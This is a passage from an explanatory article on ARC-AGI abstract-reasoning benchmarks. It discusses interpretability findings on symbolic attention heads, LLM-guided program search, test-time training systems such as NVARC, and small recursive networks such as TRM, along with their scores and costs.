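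Among the results of 2026, those from the games of ARC-AGI-3 test the claim better than those from the offline contest. The contest's private puzzles have the same format and designers as the public ones, so high scores there can't rule out the new overfitting. Other models share Inkling 2 Small's steep drop from grids to games. In ARC Prize's table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on the games in October, and Mercury 3 Preview, from the company Inception, scored 61.8% and 0.17%. Chollet and colleagues would predict such drops if the models' skill depends on familiar material, though the games also demand memory and exploration. GPT-5.6 Sol's contrasting results in mathematics and the games fit as well, since mathematics has a vast literature and the games had none.

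The leading models fit the claim less well. GPT-6 came close to full marks on the games less than six months after their release, in environments its developers had not seen. Chollet and colleagues could answer that the public games were available by then, and that developers may have trained their models on many similar ones. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. This answer also makes the claim hard to refute, since any success can be attributed to similar games in undisclosed training data. According to R&D World, ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games are bounded and deterministic.

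Good evidence supports the moderate version of the claim, that models reason much better about the kinds of problems their training covered. The stronger version, that they can reason only about such problems, has looked weaker each time models mastered a new test within months. Chollet and colleagues also wrote in January 2026 that efficiency on the grid tests would need new scientific ideas, whereas accuracy was mostly an engineering problem. The price of a high score has since fallen sharply. That does not quite prove them wrong, because efficiency in Chollet's sense includes the knowledge and practice a system needed, and an answer that is cheap to produce may depend on very expensive training.

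### Variables inside a language model

Scores can't show whether a model is using a rule or relying on many similar cases. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the answer inside the network. The main model they studied, Llama-3.1 70B, is not a reasoning model, and their task is much simpler than a grid puzzle. The model sees two sequences of arbitrary tokens, such as *iac ilege iac* and *ptest yi ptest*, and has to complete a third that begins *ks ixe*. The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is *ks*; other problems use the pattern ABB. The model got 95% right without a chain of thought.

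Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, units that each gather information from other positions in their own way. Yang and colleagues found three kinds that work in turn:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, link the last token of each solved example to the earlier token that matches it. In *iac ilege iac*, they link the third token to the first. They mostly pass on where the match stood in the example, and very little about which token it was. The third token is now marked as an A.
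- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last items of the solved examples, both marked A, and predict that an A comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, find the token that plays the part of A in the unfinished sequence and produce *ks*.

A is therefore a variable that stands for whichever token fills a role. Solvers need something like it to apply the mirror rule to new colours.

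To test whether the heads carry a token's role, the researchers made pairs of prompts in which the same token ended a solved example but had role A in one prompt and role B in the other. They ran the model on both and copied the output of a single head from one run into the other. If that head carries the role, the model should now give a higher probability to the other pattern's answer, *ixe* instead of *ks*. A small share of the heads had this effect. The researchers also switched heads off, starting with the most influential, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off uninfluential heads instead, they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same result.

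Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient for the task. "Sufficient" is somewhat too strong, because copying a head's output shows that it can steer the answer, not that these heads could solve the task without the rest of the network. But they found the same three stages in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and in tasks with letter strings and word analogies. The older GPT-2 models did badly at the task and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads.

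Language models of the generation that struggled with ARC could therefore already apply a rule, in one pass, to a combination of tokens they had almost certainly never seen. This narrows Chollet's retrieval account but doesn't refute it, because a stored procedure may have empty slots that the model fills with new items. The ABA task offers only two patterns and requires no revision, whereas a grid task requires the solver to build a rule from many possible parts. These experiments don't show that the same attention heads do that.

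Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such variables come from. They trained small networks from scratch on a similar task and measured how often changing the internal mark for a role, from A to B or from B to A, switched the answer. The change almost never switched the answer after training on 200 examples, but always did after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it switched the answer 5% of the time after training on two rules and 95% of the time after training on ten.

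In another experiment, some tokens always played role A in training and others always played role B. The networks still scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems, but those with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, because they had learned which tokens go where instead of the rule. Variety in the training data made that shortcut less useful. Knowledge coverage may therefore help both by supplying stored cases and, when the cases are varied enough, by pushing a network towards a rule that also works on new cases.

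The transformer design mattered less than expected. A plain network without attention developed variables as reliably as a transformer, though it needed about twice as many training steps. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* also finds that the data matters a great deal, but reports that model size and training details matter too. Li and Webb's networks reproduced only part of the original finding. They had abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and applied the rule by a different internal operation.

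Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called "symbolic". In classical symbolic computing, a variable works the same way whatever it contains. Yang and colleagues found that the heads' outputs retain some information about the particular tokens, although a decoder could still identify the pattern with over 98% accuracy for tokens it had never seen. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) prefer to use symbolic systems to describe the problem a mind or network has to solve, and say that the network itself only approximates such a system. They point out that misspellings or a change of tone can alter a model's behaviour, which shouldn't happen if it were following strict rules, and that people's reasoning also varies with its subject matter. The two sides overlap, since Taylor Webb is an author of all three papers.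 Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between a full symbolic system and none at all.

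## Combining a language model with program search

A language model can write possible rules as Python programs for a computer to test, instead of checking the rules in its own text. This is a form of program search, in which a system generates many programs and keeps those that reproduce the demonstrations. Some of the best results on ARC in 2024 and 2025 came from systems that worked this way.

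### A hundred million programs, or 625

People used program search on ARC before the language-model chatbots came out. Johan Sokrates Wind won the 2020 contest on the competition website Kaggle with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. The time such a search takes grows quickly with the number of steps in the rule. With 100 operations and a four-step rule, there are 100⁴ = 100 million possible programs, and a computer that tests 10,000 programs a second takes nearly three hours to try them all. A fifth step raises that to more than eleven days.

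Suppose a recogniser first selects five likely operations for each of the four steps. That leaves 5⁴ = 625 programs, which the same computer can test in less than a tenth of a second. But the search can't find the rule if any of the lists omits the right operation. If each list contains the right operation 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so only 66% of the time.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built DreamCoder, a system that learns to make such suggestions. They describe the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. DreamCoder reduces the breadth with a recogniser, a neural network that reads the examples and predicts which functions the solution will use. It reduces the depth by finding pieces of code that recur in its past solutions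 and adding them to its library as new functions. The name comes from the recogniser's training, half of which uses "dreams", problems that the system invents by assembling random programs from its library.

DreamCoder used the functions it had built up to find, in under ten minutes, a program that sorts a list of numbers. The program has five function calls, or 32 when written in the functions the system started with. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10⁷² years to find the 32-call version. DreamCoder solved 3.7% of text-editing problems within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Versions without the recogniser or without the growing library did worse in every area Ellis and colleagues compared, which did not include grid tasks.

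DreamCoder's recogniser is a clear example of pattern recognition guiding reasoning. It narrows the options, but the search still has to assemble and test a program. Wind's program shows that a search can work without a learned recogniser when the rules are short.

### Which of the fitting programs is right?

Several programs may reproduce all the demonstrations, so the system needs a way to choose. DreamCoder uses a rule from probability theory:

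best program = the one that maximises P(demonstrations | program) × P(program)

For a puzzle with definite outputs, the first factor is 1 if the program reproduces every demonstration and 0 otherwise. The second is the program's probability before anyone looks at the puzzle, which is higher for shorter programs. With 100 equally likely operations, each extra step makes a program 100 times less probable. The rule therefore picks the shortest program that fits the demonstrations.

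Without the second factor, the preference for short programs, the search could choose a program that stores the demonstration outputs and prints them. That program would fit the demonstrations perfectly but be useless on the test grid. It would also be long, because it would contain whole grids. In the mirror puzzle, reversing each row takes less Python code than listing the third, second and first cells in turn, so preferring short programs also favours the rule that works on wider grids.

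Shortness does not always settle the matter. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, describe a puzzle in which the solver must draw a new border around nested blocks of colour and work out how thick it should be. Two quite different rules fit all five demonstrations:

| | Innermost block | Correct thickness | Shape rule | Number rule |
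|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 4×3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Demonstration 2 | 1×1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Demonstration 3 | 2×2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Demonstration 4 | 3×3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Demonstration 5 | 1×1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 4×4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Under the shape rule, the thickness is the side length of the innermost block if it is square, and one less than its shorter side if it is not. Under the number rule, the thickness is the larger of the gap between the blocks and the difference between their colour digits, with an exception for single cells. Both rules need a special case, and neither is obviously shorter.

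It is fairly uncommon for a program to fit a puzzle's demonstrations but give the wrong test output. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this happened with about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations. Roughly half of these came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have corrected the error.

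### Propose, run, compare, repair, vote

With a language model as the proposer, the search usually goes like this:

1. *Propose.* The model reads the puzzle and writes many programs, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. *Run.* The interpreter runs each program on the demonstration inputs.
3. *Compare.* The system counts how many demonstration outputs each program reproduces exactly.
4. *Repair.* The model sees a promising program that failed, along with its wrong output and the correct one, and writes a new version. The new version goes back to step 2.
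5. *Vote.* When the budget runs out, the best programs run on the test input, and the system submits the output grids with the most support.

In the mirror puzzle, the interpreter would show the model exactly where a half-turn program gets the green shape wrong, and the model could use those errors to correct the rule.

Greenblatt (2024) used this method in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs and then about 3,000 repairs of the 12 most promising ones. The system solved 50% of 100 public test tasks with three guesses, and 48% with two. GPT-4o alone scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1, although on a different set of tasks. Moghe and Chin put the cost at around $400 per task.

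Without repairs, the system solved 37% of the puzzles. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, so Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% by sampling alone would take 100,000 programs per puzzle, even with the best prompt. Repair helped so much partly because GPT-4o often made small mistakes, such as being off by one cell, that were visible in the program's output.

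Greenblatt saw the result as evidence against Chollet's view that language models of that period could not adapt to a new puzzle. Six thousand random Python programs would almost never include a solution, so GPT-4o must have worked out much of the rule from the demonstrations. This argument shows that GPT-4o was not guessing at random, but a model that merely retrieved familiar procedures would also do much better than chance, so the result does not show whether GPT-4o was learning a rule or recalling something close to it.

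### Counting by program, judging shape directly

Li and colleagues compared induction with transduction by training the same network, Llama-3.1 8B, in both ways on the same artificial puzzles:

- induction: sample programs *f*₁ … *f*_B, discard any that miss a demonstration, and answer with *f*(test input) for one of the rest
- transduction: answer with the grid *y* that has the highest P(*y* | demonstrations, test input)

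The two methods scored similarly but solved mostly different puzzles. Li and colleagues retrained the networks from many random starting points to check whether this difference was luck. Program-writing networks largely solved the same puzzles as each other, as did networks that answered directly.

Programs did better at counting and at rules that combine several ideas, while direct answers did better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. These judgments are awkward to write as code because the programmer has to define exactly what "more horizontal" means for an irregular shape.

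The researchers then scaled up both methods. With 20,000 programs per puzzle, induction solved 38% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Transduction solved 43% with test-time training, which updates the network on the puzzle itself. A combined system used induction if any program fitted the demonstrations and transduction otherwise. It solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. Induction must therefore have solved at least 55 or so tasks that transduction missed, and transduction at least 75 that induction missed.

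Program search has to try many programs per puzzle to do this well. With fewer than 400, induction's score fell to 14%, while a version of transduction that used less compute still solved 32%. The models beat people on the fifth of the tasks that people found hardest, but did worse than people on the fifth that people found easiest. Li and colleagues suggest that some rules are simple to write in Python but hard for people to see, and that people find others effortless because they have prior knowledge that the training programs did not supply.

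They also compare the two methods to fast intuition and deliberate thought in psychology. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because people go back and forth between the two, whereas this system switches at most once.

### Learning from programs that failed

In all these systems, the model stays the same, even after 8,000 failed attempts. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that trains the model on its own attempts. For each task, the model writes 3,000 programs and makes 3,000 repairs. SOAR then trains the model on a selection of these and repeats the process.

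Most attempts fail, so successful programs alone would provide little training data. SOAR also uses failed programs by turning them into correct solutions to new puzzles. It runs a failed program on the original puzzle's inputs, replaces the puzzle's outputs with the program's own, and adds the new puzzle and its solution to the training data. For example, a program that rotates grids by a half turn fails the mirror puzzle, but it solves a new puzzle whose outputs are half turns of the same inputs.

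| Tasks solved, out of 400 public evaluation tasks | One program | 6,000 attempts | 6,000 attempts, after SOAR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 1.5% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

The training more than doubled the smallest model's score and put it well ahead of an untrained model 17 times its size. More search would not have produced the same gain, because the untrained 7B model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. ARC Prize had suggested that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of computation as long as something can check the answers. That can hold only while the model has a reasonable chance of proposing the right program.

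SOAR's best result, 52%, came from pooling the attempts of five models. SOAR weights each program's vote by the share of demonstrations it reproduces, so many partly correct programs can outvote a few correct ones. In the mirror puzzle, three programs that make a half-turn would each get half a vote and together outvote one correct program. At least one program from the five models gave the right answer in 57.25% of tasks, so the vote failed to select an available right answer in about 5% of tasks.

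### From Python to English

Jeremy Berman's systems work by evolution, keeping the best candidates and using them to produce the next generation. The first, which Berman describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), evolved up to 500 Python functions per puzzle. According to Moghe and Chin, it scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $29 per task.

A year later, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman replaced Python with plain English instructions and needed at most 40 candidates per puzzle. This version scored 79.6% at $8.42 per task. English can express a rule like "continue the pattern behind the grey square" without defining every term, which suits the puzzles that Li and colleagues' programs handled badly. But a language model, instead of a Python interpreter, has to follow the instructions on each demonstration. If its output doesn't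 match the demonstration, the rule may be wrong or the model may have made a mistake in applying it.

Berman also changed the model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok-4, so the higher score does not show that English is the better language for rules. Eric Pang kept Python and added a library of reusable functions inspired by DreamCoder. Pang's system scored 77.1%, nearly as high as Berman's, at an estimated $2.56 per task, less than a third of the price.

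On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the company Poetiq built a refinement system around Gemini 3 Pro. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) verified its score of 54% at about $30 per task. Gemini alone scored 31% at 81 cents per task, so the refinement system cost nearly 40 times as much. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the cost, so the method did not depend on Gemini.

### Which parts of the software matter?

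Most of these systems differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what produced a score. Moghe and Chin kept the model fixed and changed only the harness. They used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning mode switched off and tested it on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

In the main design, five copies of the model explore the puzzle and describe the patterns they find. Five more copies each read all the descriptions and write a program. In the extended design, a copy whose program fails can start two new explorers, giving them a note on which ideas to avoid.

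| Set-up | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once (one guess) | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| Writes its reasoning first (one guess) | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Explorers and programmers (two guesses) | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| The same, with renewed exploration (two guesses) | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The second guess accounts for very little of this, because the main design solved 54.75% with a single guess. Removing the scratchpad where the programmers could think before writing code lowered the score by 5.75 points. Removing repair lowered it by only 0.75 points, which could be due to chance. The number of explorers mattered most. With a single explorer, no setting solved more than 45.5%.

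Repair had only a small effect for Moghe and Chin, but Greenblatt gained 13 points from it. SOAR's untrained 7B model solved 5.6% of puzzles when all 6,000 attempts were new programs and 14.3% when half were repairs. The difference may be because Moghe and Chin allowed each programmer only one repair, and a newer model probably makes fewer of the slips that repair can fix. Repair also helps little when the whole idea behind a program is wrong.

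The border puzzle shows how that happens. In the main design, all five programmers chose the number rule. Their programs fitted every demonstration, so nothing needed repair. In the extended design, four of the five did the same, but the fifth doubted the rule and asked the new explorers whether the shape of the innermost block mattered, and they found the shape rule. A simple majority vote would have ranked the number rule's wrong answer first, by four to one. This system merges programs that give the same test output, so the number rule used only one of the two guesses, leaving the other for the shape rule.

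Across all the tasks, the harness picked a right answer about 95% of the time when at least one of its five programs produced one. Choosing better would have added little, so the system mainly needed better programs to choose from. Moghe and Chin credit renewed exploration with supplying them. In 30 of the 40 tasks that only the extended design solved, the winning programmer had used renewed exploration. But they did not run the extended design without it, so its exact contribution is uncertain. They also chose their settings on the same 400 tasks, which may have raised the scores a little.

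### The designers' knowledge

These systems may owe much of their success to what their designers knew about ARC. Wind chose grid operations that suit ARC puzzles. Greenblatt spent six days on the project and wrote separate prompts for puzzles where the grid changes size and puzzles where it doesn't. The best prompt solved 30% of puzzles with 1,024 programs per puzzle, compared with 25% for the simplest prompt. Li and colleagues started from 160 hand-written solutions to training puzzles, along with a library of functions that find objects and detect symmetry. Even Moghe and Chin, who did no training on ARC, told their explorers to look for symmetries, colour changes and counts.

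In Chollet's terms, all of this is prior knowledge, which counts against a system. Li and colleagues reply that their 400,000 training puzzles are only remixes of the 160 solutions, and that writing more solutions by hand barely helped. This is a fair response to the objection that the system needs huge amounts of data, but it doesn't address the library, which contains much of the core knowledge needed to solve the puzzles.

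The seriousness of the objection depends on what the designer supplies. People bring a sense of objects and symmetry to the puzzles, so giving a program functions for them arguably supplies only what people already have. Supplying solutions modelled on particular ARC puzzles is harder to defend. SOAR uses ordinary Python and no human solutions, so it avoids both kinds of help, but it was still trained on the 400 public training tasks and could check its answers to them.

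Wind's program solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 21% of the hidden ones, probably because the hidden tasks were harder. Wind had seen the public tasks while designing the program, so tuning could also explain the gap. But a small version of Li and colleagues' system, which learned only from the training tasks and data derived from them, fell by a similar amount, from 36.5% to 19%.

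Models without a harness have since outscored all of these systems. At its highest reasoning effort, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Berman's score on ARC-AGI-1 at about 1/400 of the price, and Poetiq's score on ARC-AGI-2 at less than 1/700 of the price. A special harness was therefore unnecessary in the long run, and models could learn in training much of what the designers had built by hand.

Reasoning models still propose and test rules, but they do both in their chain of thought, using their own judgment instead of an interpreter to check the rules. ARC Prize also expected companies to move general refinement methods inside their commercial systems, where outsiders can't easily tell what the model does alone. The external loop is still useful when the model has to be small, as in Frieder's entry in the 2026 offline contest.

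## Training a network on the puzzle itself

Program search writes a puzzle's rule as code, while test-time training stores the rule in a network's weights. Before answering a puzzle, the system briefly trains the network on that puzzle's demonstrations, and it discards the changes afterward. Chollet and colleagues credit this method with the top scores in the offline contests of both 2024 and 2025. Some researchers have also trained small networks on grids alone. These networks offer the most direct test of whether a machine needs language to solve a grid task.

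### Three demonstrations, 250 practice puzzles

A language model normally picks up a new task from the examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested whether changing the weights would work better. A puzzle has only about three demonstrations, far fewer examples than a network usually needs, so the system has to make more practice material out of them:

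1. *Hold one out.* The system removes one demonstration and treats it as the test. Three demonstrations give three practice puzzles with known answers, and changing the order of the remaining demonstrations gives more.
2. *Transform.* It rotates, reflects and recolours each practice puzzle, treating all the grids in the same way. Four rotations, each with or without a reflection, make eight versions before any colours change. Akyürek and colleagues stopped at 250 practice puzzles per task.
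3. *Train.* It updates an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original weights alone.
4. *Predict.* The adapted network answers the real test input in several transformed versions.
5. *Undo and vote.* The system reverses each transformation. It keeps the three most common answers from each kind of transformation and submits the two that are most common overall.

In the mirror puzzle, holding out the green pair leaves only the red one, which fits either a mirror or a half turn. The network has to predict the green output, so training makes the mirror more likely and the half turn less likely. The transformations also help with the layout of the text. Giving every grid a quarter turn changes the rule to a top-to-bottom flip, which a model can carry out by copying whole rows. Four of the eight versions have this easier rule, which can help a vote over all eight.

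Training lowers the following loss, where *K* is the number of demonstrations left in the practice puzzle:

loss = − log P(held-out output | all *K* demonstrations, held-out input) − sum over *k* = 2 … *K* of log P(output *k* | demonstrations 1 … *k* − 1, input *k*)

The first part of the loss is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct held-out output. The second part applies the same penalty to the demonstrations that stay in the prompt, starting with the second demonstration because nobody could infer the rule before seeing the first.

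Akyürek and colleagues tested what each ingredient contributes, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they had already trained on artificial grid puzzles. They gave it 80 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, 20 from each of four difficulty levels, and allowed two guesses per test input.

| Version | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Loss on the held-out output only | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
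| Practice on single pairs, with no demonstrations in the prompt | 18 |
| No rotations, reflections or colour swaps | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

(The paper prints some of these numbers as percentages, but the losses it reports, such as "16 tasks" or 55%, fit only if 29 is a number of tasks.)

The transformations mattered most, probably because a handful of untransformed practice puzzles is easy to memorise. The drop from 29 to 18 suggests that the network gains more from practising how to infer a rule from demonstrations than from learning the individual pairs. Sharing one adapter among all the tasks also hurt performance, which makes sense when every task has a different rule.

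A reasoning model tests and corrects its rule in text over a long chain of thought. Test-time training does something similar in the network's weights, where each update reduces the error on a known output.

Larger models did better before test-time training, but afterwards the models with one and three billion parameters solved the same number of tasks. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% on the full public evaluation set. Combined with a program-writing system, it scored 61.9%, about the same as the average person.

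### NVARC and its artificial puzzles

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won the 2025 contest. According to ARC Prize (2025), their entry combined an improved version of the 2024 winners' test-time training with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that learns from grids alone. The entry cost about 20 cents per task.

According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), NVARC's main model started as Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The team cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens, including the ten colours, a line break and a few markers, so it can no longer read or write words. They then trained it on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them artificial. A language model wrote the artificial puzzles and the code that produces their grids.

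For each contest task, the system trains a fresh adapter on 128 transformed copies of the demonstrations, which takes 3 to 15 minutes on one of the contest's processors. It then searches for answers to the test input in 16 transformed views. In each view, it builds output grids token by token and keeps every partial grid whose overall probability is above 0.2. At most four complete grids can qualify in one view, because the probabilities of five would add up to more than 1.

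The system turns the surviving grids back to the original orientation and ranks them:

score = number of times the search found the grid − average of (−log P(grid)) over eight new views

A correct answer should be probable in every view of the puzzle. An answer that is probable only because of a quirk of one orientation will get low probabilities in the other views, which lowers the second part of its score.

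It is uncertain how much of NVARC's success came from training on the puzzle itself. In a small check by Nguyen and Trinh, the released model solved 2 of 30 unseen artificial tasks without test-time training and 6 with it. On 18 real test inputs, it solved 2 without the training and 3 with it. These tests are too small to give a reliable estimate, and the 3.26 million training samples may have contributed more than the few minutes of training on each task.

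Adding a program search to NVARC helped a little. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a search program with no neural network. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Together with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses semi-private tasks. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's base model alone on the same tasks four times and got between 28.5% and 29.9%.

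### 96,000 new puzzles that did not help

Artificial puzzles made up most of NVARC's training, so better puzzles might improve it. Nguyen and Trinh designed a small programming language for grid rules and used an automatic search to choose 12,000 rules written in it. One rule selects the object that extends least along a certain diagonal, shifts it up by one cell, and draws the original above the shifted copy.

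They checked the rules and puzzles more strictly than earlier builders of such collections reported. A new rule had to behave differently from all the accepted ones on a fixed set of test grids; different code was not enough. This check rejected more than half of the 89,600 candidates, mostly because they duplicated another rule's behaviour or failed to run on enough of the grids. For each puzzle, the closest competing rules also had to fail on at least two of the six pairs. The mirror puzzle would not pass if swapping the first and third columns were among its competitors, because that rule fits every pair. Finally, they rejected any puzzle that could be solved by one of twelve simple shortcuts, such as copying a demonstration's output.

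The result was 95,993 puzzles, and none of the networks trained on them beat one trained on real ARC tasks.

| Extra training for NVARC's released model | Average score on semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 28.96% |
| 1,920 records of real ARC tasks | 31.72% |
| The same, with better scheduling on the four processors | 33.06% |
| Real tasks and all 95,993 artificial ones | 28.61% |

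Repeated runs of the same system typically differed by about two points, so the gain from the real tasks is modest. But the artificial puzzles clearly didn't bring a large improvement, despite their large number.

The artificial puzzles differ from the real ones in ways that a network could easily pick up. The output is the same size as the input in 70% of pairs in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, but in only 10% of the artificial pairs. The artificial puzzles use a new set of colours in every pair, while real ones often keep the same background throughout. The artificial puzzles' rules also apply their steps in a fixed order, whereas rules in ARC-AGI-2 can interact or depend on a cue in the grid. This supports the moderate form of Chollet and colleagues' claim about knowledge coverage. A large set of carefully made puzzles is of little use if it covers the wrong rules.

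### Reasoning models on the same hardware

Nguyen and Trinh also tried two open reasoning models within the contest's limits. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own chains of thought, all of which had ended in a correct grid. This training and a new procedure for running the model raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from the procedure. It gave every test input one long attempt before any input got a second, limited the length of each chain of thought, and had the model write a Python program after each answer that could be checked against the demonstrations.

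Their best score, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each layer of this model contains 512 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. All the experts still take up memory, so Nguyen and Trinh removed up to 216 per layer and used the freed memory to run more attempts at once. The model got worse when they kept only the experts used most often on ARC puzzles. The successful version also kept experts that the model needs for writing programs.

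Neither reasoning model changed its weights during the contest run, yet the better one scored over 20 points higher than the best version of NVARC. The contest's hardware limits therefore no longer favour small networks that train on each puzzle. But the better reasoning model is also much larger than NVARC, so its higher score doesn't show that reasoning in text is a better method than test-time training.

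Frieder scored 87.22% with the same base model, tasks, processors and time limit. In Frieder's system, several agents independently write and test programs, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids. Frieder also removed some of the model's experts and stored the rest at three bits per weight. One submission used weights trained by reinforcement learning on records of earlier runs. The 30-point difference from Nguyen and Trinh can't come from the base model, and Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

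Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with a score of 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Test-time adaptation can mean that a network changes its weights, as NVARC's did, or that an agent keeps notes while its weights stay the same, so it's unclear how much the winners still relied on test-time training.

### Two small networks that revise their answers

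Unlike the systems of Akyürek and colleagues, NVARC and Frieder, which all start from a language model, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small network for Sudoku, mazes and grid tasks. It repeatedly passes its internal state through two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. Its designers trained it with deep supervision, which means correcting the network's answer after every round of revision instead of only at the end.

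The hierarchy of fast and slow loops that drew attention in HRM may not be why the model worked. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis ARC Prize published in August 2025, traced the score mainly to other features. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that follow-up analyses attributed much of the performance to deep supervision and to training on many transformed copies of each puzzle.

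The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, supports that view because it drops the hierarchy and performs better. It has a single small network, *f*, which works with the input grid *x*, the current answer *y*, and a hidden state *z* that serves as a numerical scratchpad.

```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:
        z = f(x, y, z)    (update the scratchpad)
    y = f(y, z)           (revise the answer)
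```

TRM uses the same network repeatedly, which gives it many steps of computation without adding weights. It also predicts every cell of the grid at once, so it avoids the difficulty GPT-4o had in writing a reflection from left to right. According to ARC Prize, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with seven million parameters.

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested a released version of TRM on the 400 public evaluation tasks. It scored 40% by voting across its answers to 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle, and 29.25% by answering only the original. TRM got 38.25% right after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the fourth. At least in this version, repeated revision adds little after training, though it may still help the network learn.

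TRM receives each puzzle with a label, which selects a list of numbers that the network learned for that puzzle during training. The researchers' most surprising result was that replacing this label with a blank or random one lowered the score from 40% to zero.

The correct test outputs were not in TRM's training data, so this is probably not a sign that it merely looks up memorised answers. A more likely explanation is that the label's numbers hold the rule. An input grid alone doesn't show whether to flip it or rotate it, so the network has to get that information from somewhere else. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the numbers act as a stored program and the rest of the network as the interpreter that runs it, though they haven't looked inside the network to check. If they are right, TRM cannot solve a new puzzle just by reading its demonstrations and must first be trained on them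 under a new label.

### A plain transformer for 67 cents

Counting the labels also makes TRM much larger. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* (Vakde, 2025) estimates that the table of labels contains hundreds of millions of trainable numbers, in addition to the seven million in the core network. TRM uses only a tiny part of the table for any one puzzle, so seven million fairly describes the size of what it uses on each puzzle, but not how much it learned in training.

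Vakde's own system is an ordinary transformer with no recursion. The first version had four layers and 28 million parameters, and scored 27.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Vakde (2026) reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that an improved version with eight layers reached 44%. This version took an hour and a half to train on one consumer graphics card, and training it and generating the answers cost 67 cents in total.

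The network starts with random weights and trains on about a thousand puzzles at once, including the demonstrations of the ones it has to solve. It has two features that suit grids:

- **A label shared by the whole puzzle.** The network adds the same learned list of numbers to every token of every pair, including the transformed copies. The pairs differ in their grids but have the rule in common, so the label is a natural place to store the rule.
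- **Three coordinates for every cell.** Two give the column and row, and the third tells whether the cell belongs to the input or the output. The two grids thus lie on top of each other like sheets of paper, and a cell has the same column and row as its counterpart.

To answer a puzzle, the network receives the test input and the label, but not the demonstrations. It answers many rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the puzzle, and the system submits the two most common grids among its answers.

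| Version of Vakde's network | Public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44% |
| Also trained to predict the input grids | about 40% |
| Ordinary one-dimensional positions | 24% |
| No puzzle label | 24% |
| A separate network for each puzzle | 20% |

In 2025, Vakde suspected that the first version succeeded because it predicted the input grids as well as the outputs, which few earlier systems did. The new tests provided evidence against that idea, and Vakde now attributes most of the success to the coordinates and the label.

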